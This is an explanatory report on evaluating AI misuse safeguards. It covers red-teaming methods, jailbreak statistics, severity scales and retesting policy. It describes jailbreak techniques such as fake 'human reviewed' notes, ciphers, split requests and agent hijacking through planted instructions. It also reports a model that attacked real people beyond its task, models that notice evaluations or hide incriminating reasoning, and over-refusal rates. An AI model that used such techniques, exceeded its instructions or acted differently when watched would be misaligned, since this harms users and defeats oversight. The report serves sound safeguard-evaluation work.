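According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. New real-time monitoring can block actions outside the task. The institute also designs its tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

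Clearer instructions probably wouldn't have prevented the attacks. In follow-up experiments, the institute repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The controls therefore have to be technical, and a developer should ask to see them before handing over a model with its safeguards off. The developer should also allow for delays, since the British pause lasted about two months, twice as long as the American review window.

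## Testing a safeguard and reading the numbers

Evaluators have five main ways to test a safeguard: expert red-teaming, automated attack search, fixed sets of harmful requests, public bounties, and tests on harmless traffic. These methods measure different things, so a safeguard can look strong on one test and weak on another. A figure such as "blocks 99% of attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it and how many tries a real attacker would get.

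### Expert red-teaming

For an expert red-teaming exercise, the developer or the agency writes a list of requests that the system should refuse, with criteria for deciding whether an answer would really help someone do harm. Specialists then try to get those answers in any way they can. They mostly look for a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI succeeded against every system it tested up to December 2025, so recording only whether the team succeeded would not help much. The effort the team needed differs between systems, and Clymer and colleagues use it to estimate risk.

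The hours needed to find a jailbreak can also mislead on their own, because a jailbreak may get past the safeguards and still produce poor answers. For example, a heavily disguised request can confuse the main model as well as the classifier. UK AISI therefore times how long its experts need to find a jailbreak whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A useful report also includes the share of listed requests that the jailbreak got the model to answer.

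Expert red-teaming gives the best evidence about skilled, determined attackers. It is less informative about beginners, whom UK AISI expects to take far longer than its own staff. The result also depends on a few people, and another team might find a successful attack within hours or not at all.

### What the government teams found in 2025

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", which the company uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic, the agencies found weaknesses before and after the models' release. Some attacks inserted false notes into the conversation, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed it. Others disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into pieces that looked harmless.

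One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the classifiers' usual detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because patching that one jailbreak would have left similar ones working. The government teams also built an automated system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it until it became an effective universal one.

These findings are good evidence that the tests uncovered real flaws and that Anthropic acted on them. They are weak evidence of how strong the classifiers were afterwards, because Anthropic did not publish how many hours the teams spent or how often their attacks succeeded.

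According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on the company's biological safeguards. OpenAI fixed some of these flaws by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. It also tested its improved monitors on a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

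A count of flaws is hard to interpret, because a dozen reports could come from a weak safeguard or a thorough testing team. UK AISI judged overall that the full system became substantially stronger during the work. The last attacks needed sophisticated techniques, which is better evidence of this than the count.

In CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, the attacker was an outsider trying to take over an innocent user's agent, whereas in a misuse test the attacker is the user. CAISI found two software flaws that could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. At first CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI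 fixed both flaws within one business day.

The 50% is the success rate of a finished attack. It does not measure how likely an attacker was to discover the attack, and it does not mean that the protections were half effective. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and about a 97% chance in five.

### How the expert hours have changed

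UK AISI's best-known timings concern biology, but the government test results in OpenAI's 2026 system cards are about cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

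In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described several rounds of attack and repair. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

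OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better result from four private organisations. They found no jailbreak that met the card's criteria, which required it to unlock prohibited behaviour and leave the model able to do the relevant tasks. The card's section on jailbreak red-teaming gives no result from a government tester, so it does not add to the series of UK AISI results.

| Published | System | Type of misuse | Testers | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
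|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of two leading systems | Biological | UK AISI | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological | UK AISI | Over 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | UK AISI | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | UK AISI | Often within hours, in every round |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber and other misuse | Four private organisations | No qualifying jailbreak found; hours not given |

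The table suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI put the time needed to get harmful content outside biological misuse at 10 minutes. A cyber jailbreak in April 2026 took six hours, which is a large improvement, although Davies's category covered more than hacking.

Cyber jailbreaks did not clearly become harder to find between April and July. But the July testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the classifiers' outputs as they worked, which would have saved them time. Attackers also get better, as Davies points out, so six hours of work may reflect more skill than it did a year earlier. Even allowing for this, expert teams could break some of the industry's most heavily tested cyber safeguards fairly quickly in mid-2026.

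Each timing is also a single event. If a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about two hours to about 280 (a 95% interval). The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours is more convincing than either figure alone, partly because the second attack required a new technique, but a difference between six hours and eight would mean very little.

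### Automated attack search

In an automated search, a program generates attacks, sends them to the system, scores the answers and builds on the attacks that came closest to succeeding. It can try far more variations than people could. The result measures how well a safeguard withstands a large number of attacks, at least of the kinds the program can generate.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on such searches for GPT-5.6, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip. One chip would need about 80 years to do that much work. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

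- With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.
- With the original safeguards on, the attack solved 10.0%.
- After OpenAI added more protections, the same attack solved none.

The final 0% shows that OpenAI fixed this attack, but a different attack could still succeed. UK AISI's experts often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for the same family of models. A large automated search is therefore a poor substitute for skilled people, who can abandon an approach and try something the program's designers did not anticipate. Automated search and skilled people also work well together, as the government teams showed when they used automation to improve a jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers.

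Computing totals are a poor way to compare tests. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its search on GPT-6 Astra, less than a third of the GPT-5.6 figure. But the Astra figure leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing, so the Astra test could have been the harder one. A reviewer would learn more from the number of different attack methods and the best success rate before and after repairs.

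### Fixed sets of harmful requests

A fixed set is a list of requests that evaluators send to every model, recording how many it refuses. It is cheap, anyone with the list can repeat it, and it allows direct comparisons between models. But the score depends heavily on what is in the set. Three tests of biological safeguards gave very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family:

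| Test | What the testers examined | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severe biology requests | Model alone | 94.3% safe | 99.8% safe |
| OpenAI's jailbreak set, severe biology | Model alone | 10.3% refused | 98.2% refused |
| SecureBio's BioTIER, high-risk requests | Model with safeguards | 66.2% refused | 82.9% refused |

A company advertising the 94.3% and a critic quoting the 10.3% could both be telling the truth. OpenAI had attacking models write the jailbreak set to defeat its earlier models, so it expected Sol to do badly. The set is a good measure of how much Astra improved against those attacks, but its results overstate how easily an ordinary user could jailbreak Sol.

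Astra's 98.2% has the opposite problem, because OpenAI had trained Astra to resist attacks of this kind. To make the test fairer, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The published score combines the two halves, so readers cannot tell whether Astra did worse on the unfamiliar half.

The outside test results are less favorable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best models on BioTIER refuse over 90% of high-risk requests, a level that neither Sol nor Astra reached. BioTIER counts an evasive answer as a refusal if a jury of AI models judges that it did not really answer the question. SecureBio has also cautioned that the answers models do give can vary a lot in risk.

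Margins of error can give false comfort because they don't account for attacks left out of the test set. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59.0%. Astra's 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% accounts only for chance in which prompts ended up in the set.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how much persistence helps an attacker. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreaks and each try is independent, it has only about a 41% chance of refusing ten in a row. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which attackers adapt over several messages and the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. Plotting how the pass rate falls as n rises gives a much closer picture of what a persistent attacker would experience.

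### Public bounties

Anthropic finds that public bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, produce many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at complex attacks that need deep technical knowledge. Bounty participants usually have the same access as ordinary customers, so the jailbreaks they find are realistic.

A bug bounty that turns up no jailbreaks is hard to interpret. The developer rarely knows how many people tried or for how long, so a month without reports could mean that the safeguard is strong or that nobody was interested. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may also not report it if criminals would pay more than the reward. A developer can make the result more informative by publishing the number of active participants and the hours they say they spent.

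Bounties are most useful after release. UK AISI expects that during deployment more people will try to get around a safeguard, and that people will invent new ways to do it. It suggests a bounty as one way to monitor the risk continuously.

### Tests on harmless traffic

A classifier that blocked every request would get a perfect score on a set of harmful ones, so evaluators also send harmless requests and count the false positives. OpenAI suspects that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

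SecureBio's test includes both harmful and harmless requests. Astra stopped more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it also refused more of the harmless ones, with a false positive rate of 4.7% compared with about 1% for Sol. In OpenAI's own test of harmless biology requests, wrongful refusals rose less, from 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra.

Whether a block is a mistake can depend on who is asking. OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks under the standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, its access programme for verified defenders. When tasks involved writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of them under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI deliberately restricts this work for the general public, so the low figure does not mean the classifier malfunctioned. A legitimate defender without special access would still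 see nearly all of those blocks as false positives.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked a council of security advisers where its safeguards might hinder legitimate work. The advisers recommended leaving many kinds of authorised vulnerability research open to ordinary users, if the work is limited to software the users own, open-source code or a laboratory setting. Such advice helps a developer decide which requests to count as harmless, but it does not show how often the safeguards block them.

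Developers can replay real conversations to estimate how often a problem will occur. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the last reply. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method against real traffic from an earlier model, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. A developer could also run a new classifier over past conversations to estimate how many users it would interrupt. OpenAI's sample covered only ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, so a similar sample could miss problems among business customers.

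#### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Even a small false-positive rate produces many mistaken blocks, because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others:

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 1 |
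| Harmless | 999,900 | About 5,000 | About 994,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 5,100 | About 994,900 |

Only about 2% of the blocked requests are malicious. If the developer banned every user after one block, it would ban about 50 innocent people for each attacker, assuming each request came from a different person.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests that are blocked. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics, then a slower model to reason about whether to block the answer. In the example, suppose the second check clears 98% of the harmless requests flagged by the first and confirms 95% of the malicious ones. About 100 harmless and 94 malicious requests would remain, so nearly half of the final blocks would be correct. The second check would also let through about five malicious requests that the first had flagged.

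The number of blocks is a poor measure of success. OpenAI wrote that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. Without a false-positive rate, a reader cannot tell how much of the increase came from blocking attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users, and let them retry blocked requests on less capable models.

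### How many tries an attacker gets

Testers often report that no attack succeeded, which is more reassuring the more attacks they tried. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. After 300 failed attacks, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. The 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attacks.

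Even a 1% success rate per try gives a persistent attacker a good chance of getting through. With 100 independent tries, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer bans the attacker after five tries, that chance drops to about 5%.

In this example, a ban reduces the attacker's chance of success much more than a moderately better classifier would. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% would still let someone with 100 tries through about 39% of the time. But the ban works only if the attacker can't easily come back. With 20 accounts and five tries on each, the attacker has 100 tries again and a 63% chance of success. Testers should therefore check how easy it is to open a new account after a ban.

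Even after the 300 clean tries, testers cannot rule out a 63% chance that a person with 100 tries would beat the safeguard. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, they would need about 5,800 clean tries.

#### Where independence fails

These calculations assume that the result of one try doesn't help predict the next, which is rarely true of jailbreaks. Suppose the 300 tries consisted of ten basic ideas, each in 30 wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together. The testers would in effect have made ten independent tries, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 26% rather than 1%. Reports should therefore give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of prompts.

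Attackers also learn from their failures. If one disguise fails and another nearly works, a skilled person will refine the second, so the hundredth try is more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula would understate the risk. The formula can also overstate the risk when an attacker has only one idea, because repeating a failed request 100 times adds little to the chance of success.

Failures can also cluster, because a disguise that gets one request past a monitor will probably work again. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the risky cyber examples and 94.8% of the biological ones. If an attack needed three requests and the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each, all three would get through less than 1% of the time. That chance would probably be higher if the attacker reused a disguise that worked. The jailbreaks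 that let GPT-5.6 complete long hacking tasks must have evaded the safeguards over many steps.

The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for something different. More tries can't solve this problem. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack can make tests of monitors misleading.

### Why a clean result may mislead

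When testers report no jailbreak, the simplest explanation is that they did not try for long enough. A pre-launch campaign of several thousand hours is large by current standards, but 10,000 users could exceed it by each spending an hour looking for jailbreaks. Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after a campaign of that kind. "No jailbreak found" may also mean only that none of the jailbreaks found met the criteria. The four organisations that tested Astra could have found narrow or low-quality jailbreaks without changing the headline result.

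A clean result can also become outdated when someone invents a new attack, as UK AISI did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Evaluators can rerun every jailbreak they know, as OpenAI did for Astra, where old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced the exploits targeted by the test. OpenAI then searched for new methods and found additional jailbreaks that did elicit help with exploits. It mitigated these jailbreaks, which it would have missed if it had tested only the old ones.

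A newer problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.5's written reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 22.1% of samples that the model suspected its behaviour was being evaluated. The rate was 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that Apollo found such awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. The Astra figure may not be directly comparable, because models that write out more reasoning have more opportunity to mention a test.

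Apollo was testing for deception, not resistance to jailbreaks, so these percentages do not show that any safeguard result is wrong. They are still a reason to be cautious about test results for refusal training. A model that detects signs of a test might refuse a harmful request that it would answer in ordinary use, and the test would overstate its safety. A separate classifier that only scores text is probably less exposed to this problem, which is another reason to test the layers separately.

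Counting how often models explicitly mention being tested may miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Fewer mentions would therefore not prove that models had stopped noticing tests.

More realistic tests should help. To study how its coding agents behave, OpenAI restarted real work sessions from the middle and simulated the tools the agent would use. Another model, asked to pick out the original session from a pair, was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Testers could similarly hide harmful requests in replayed conversations. This would work best for plain requests, because many jailbreaks contain strange wording or encodings that would look suspicious in any conversation.

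## Deciding on release, and retesting when a safeguard changes

A safeguard test produces a list of jailbreaks, the effort each one took, and an estimate of how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks. If the developer and the agency wrote down a threshold beforehand, they can compare the results with it. But if someone finds a jailbreak after launch, or one the threshold didn't anticipate, the two sides have to agree on how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government could not agree about Amazon's finding, and customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

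### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

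- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The score drops if only an expert could tell the useful outputs from the useless ones.
- Breadth is the number of targets and tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
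- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. Scorers may raise that level but not lower it. For example, they may raise it because no quick fix exists or because the jailbreak revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

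Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from the two ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

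The Frontier Model Forum has since released its own version 1.0, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. The forum scores each axis from zero to three and calls the last three axes capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. No government agency appears to have adopted either version.

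### Two jailbreaks scored

The table applies the forum's axes to Amazon's finding and to an invented jailbreak. In the invented case, a researcher spends three weeks and $20,000 on computing to produce a page of text that, when pasted in front of a request, makes a leading model comply with 45 of 50 prohibited cyber requests (90%), from writing malware to finding unknown flaws. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines a universal attack as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

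| Axis (0 to 3) | Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's evidence | Amazon's finding, on officials' account | Invented jailbreak, kept secret | Invented jailbreak, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | Scoring stops | 9 | 9 | 12 |

These scores are illustrative, and another scorer could reasonably score several items a point higher or lower. The sums may differ from the forum's final ratings because capability gain limits how much the other scores count.

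Amazon's finding gets either the lowest or the highest score for capability gain, depending on whose account the scorer accepts. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which means no gain. Some officials said that Amazon had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which would earn a three, the forum's score for a jailbroken model that performs about as well as one without safeguards. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which experiment to run, though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute. CAISI could then have tried Amazon's prompts on other models before anyone wrote a directive.

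Even then, the scorer has to decide whether to rate what the technique produced or what a variation of it might produce. Officials were worried about the variations. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process to reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test them on models from several companies. This would give officials evidence about the variations, but it would take longer than the one day the government allowed itself in June.

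The choice of baseline is also debatable. The forum gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. A jailbreak that helps with this adds little, because attackers can already buy the service or use a less protected model. One company's score therefore depends partly on how well its competitors protect their models. That makes sense for measuring added risk, but a jailbreak's score could drop to zero without the developer fixing anything.

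A finding can also score zero for severity even though the safeguard failed to block something it should have. For example, Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to write one exploit demonstration, and Anthropic's published list of cyber tasks its classifiers should block includes exploit development, as "high-risk dual use".

The invented jailbreak scores 9 if the researcher keeps it secret and 12 if not. The lower score rests on the assumption that no criminal has found it independently, which nobody can be sure of. It is also the same score that the officials' version of Amazon's finding gets, although the two would need different responses. An attacker could stumble on Amazon's technique but would have to do a lot of manual work to use it, while the secret jailbreak is hard to find and takes almost no effort to use.

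#### Criticism of the scale

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. A jailbreak would get the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in a model that can act on a company's live systems, where it could do far more damage.

This has happened before with CVSS, the scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its draft. CVSS severity scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and switched to a decision procedure that takes more context into account. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip adding context to jailbreak scores, as they did with CVSS.

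It also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer one owned by an independent standards body such as OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. The author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the companies do have a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, is helping draft the scale, and it called Amazon's finding minor based on its own comparison with weaker models.

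CNAS has proposed a different set of four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's, which cover the fourth, "depth", only indirectly. Depth separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that hold up over a long conversation or a long agentic task. According to CNAS, UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours but needed days to extend the attack to agentic work. That difference matters a lot for hacking, because an attack on a real network takes many steps.

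### The possible outcomes and who chooses

A severity score does not determine what happens to the model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model. CNAS lists increasingly strong responses, from a patch, to identity checks, to cutting off public access, but does not tie them to particular scores.

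Suppose the government's testers find the invented jailbreak on day 20 of a 30-day review. The developer could release the model on schedule and rely on monitoring and bans to catch people who use the jailbreak. That is reasonable for a minor jailbreak but hard to defend for one that a novice can paste in. The developer could instead release the model only to vetted users, who have less reason to attack it. The main danger would then be a stolen account.

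The developer could also retrain its classifier and ask the same testers to attack again. Ten days may be enough to block that page of text, but probably not to show that similar pages are blocked too. If the repair doesn't hold, the developer can delay the release.

| Outcome | Who decides in the United States | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer | GPT-5.6, although UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks |
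| Release to vetted users | The developer; officials clear the early partners under the June order | Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department approved a list |
| Fix and retest | The developer, unless the government has restricted the model | Fable 5 |
| Delay | The developer, sometimes at the government's request | GPT-5.6, limited to a small group for about two weeks |

No evaluator in the table can veto a release. CAISI can report a weakness, and the Commerce Department can use export controls, as it did in June, but no rule set in advance links the two. Under the unpublished framework, the review involves various officials rather than a single office, and Axios reported in September that companies still didn't know who reviews the models. A developer could receive an objection from one official and be unable to tell whether it is the government's position.

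Newer federal guidance also leaves the release decision to the company. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. The agencies recommend that a developer start or resume a deployment only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

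In Britain the developer alone decides whether to release a model, since UK AISI has no power over that decision. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model but does not approve models before launch.

### Why evaluators do not certify models as safe

UK AISI judged in 2024 that the science was not mature enough to give developers the certificate they would like from testing, and its later results support that judgement. By December 2025 its testers had jailbroken every system they examined, so AISI could not honestly have certified that the safeguards would hold.

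Better science may not remove the problem. In June 2026, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, Resilient Cyber reports. The proof concerns whether a bypass exists, not how hard it is to find. FAR.AI's search, which combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques, found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, putting the cost for those models above $14,200. All four models can presumably be broken, but an official deciding on a release would want to know that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than two hundred times as much to break as Grok 4.5.

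Evaluators can therefore report that a particular team, with a stated budget and level of access, failed to break a particular version, which is more useful than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". That statement stays true even if someone else breaks the model a month later, and it leaves the company responsible for its decision to release the model.

### When the safeguard changes after the test

A report on one version of a classifier is useful only while that version is running, and developers update classifiers often. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber classifier in June, loosened its biology classifier in August, and released Fable 5.1 with looser cyber safeguards in September. CAISI's favourable verdict in June covers only the June cyber classifier and the one before it.

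With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also changed what the safeguards block. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Less than three months earlier, the Commerce Department had pulled Fable 5 over a technique that mostly involved looking for vulnerabilities. The list of prohibited requests used in testing therefore has to be updated along with the classifier, because a tester who reused the June list would record failures where the model was behaving as Anthropic intended.

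Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Some of that drop comes from permitting more requests, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier has become more accurate. Two outside organisations, which Anthropic did not name, tested the new cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the same as in Anthropic's draft scale, testers could still have found jailbreaks one severity level lower.

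#### Choosing a trigger

A developer and an agency can agree in advance on what should prompt a new test. They have five main options.

| Trigger | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | New holes opened by an update | Far too many tests; slows urgent repairs |
| A change above a set size | Major rewrites | A small change can open a serious hole |
| A new jailbreak | The reported attack and its relatives | Misses attacks that nobody reports |
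| A more capable model | Old gaps that have become more dangerous | Misses updates between models |
| A fixed interval | Better attack methods, even if the product is unchanged | A hole may stay open until the next test |

Retesting after every change could make the product less safe. Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes that the developer patches new jailbreaks within a day. If the developer had to wait several weeks for a government test before releasing each patch, attackers could keep using the known jailbreak in the meantime.

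A size limit avoids this if the two sides measure size sensibly. One way is to run the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests and count the decisions that changed. Suppose the set contains 1,000 dangerous requests, and the new classifier blocks 25 that the old one allowed but allows 30 that the old one blocked. The overall detection rate falls by only half a percentage point, even though attackers can now use 30 requests that used to be blocked. The agreement should therefore limit the number of newly allowed dangerous requests rather than the drop in the overall detection rate.

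Waiting for a new jailbreak works only if people report what they find. Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical misuse. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. An attacker who prefers to keep a jailbreak for later use would not report it even to a good programme.

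A new model can make an unchanged classifier inadequate. If the model is better at hacking, each harmful request the classifier misses does more harm. The model may also be able to decode messages that the classifier can't. Regular tests are also useful because new attacks can make older results less reassuring even when no developer has changed its product, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking did in February 2026.

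The most workable arrangement probably combines testing by the developer with retesting by the agency. The developer could run its stored attacks and harmless requests against every update and send the agency the results. The agency would run its own tests when an update allows more than an agreed number of dangerous requests that were previously blocked, when someone reports a severe jailbreak, or before a more capable model goes on sale. It would also test at least every six months. This resembles the change plans that regulators agree to in advance for some medical devices. Continuous access would make the arrangement easier, and in 2025 Anthropic was already giving CAISI and UK AISI access to its systems at several stages of development.

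### The changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It had concluded in the model's system card that Fable 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A student asking about cell division might get an answer from a weaker model instead. On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the block, which cut how often questions went to a weaker model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

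The company first rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5.

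The 85% figure measures convenience for users, and Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the update. A classifier that went from catching 99 of 100 dangerous requests to catching 90 could produce the same 85% as one that still catches 99. The update may well have been low-risk, since it was aimed at everyday health and education questions. But retraining can change how a classifier handles disguised requests, and ordinary traffic contains very few of those.

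There is no public evidence that any government agency retested the biology safeguards, though an unpublished test is possible. Anthropic's August post describes only the company's own checks and the experts' comments. The September announcement of Fable 5.1 mentions outside tests of the cyber safeguards but none of the biology safeguards. The US government did help Anthropic develop a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, but setting up that access is not a test of how well the block works for everyone else.

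Even if no agency tested the August update, Anthropic did not break its June promises, which covered major new models and safeguards built in response to jailbreaks or misuse. The update was a response to complaints about false positives. Leaving out such updates is a significant omission, because a developer that loosens a safeguard to please customers has a commercial reason to believe the result is safe. An outside test would therefore be more useful after such a change than after a repair that makes the safeguard stricter.

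### Models with published weights

Retesting helps little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without its classifiers and undo its refusal training with a little further training. Even without such changes, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, according to *State of Jailbreaks*.

The US framework excludes open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese model families. In August, officials were considering extending it to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). If they do, reviewers will need to base their judgement on something other than a safeguard evaluation.

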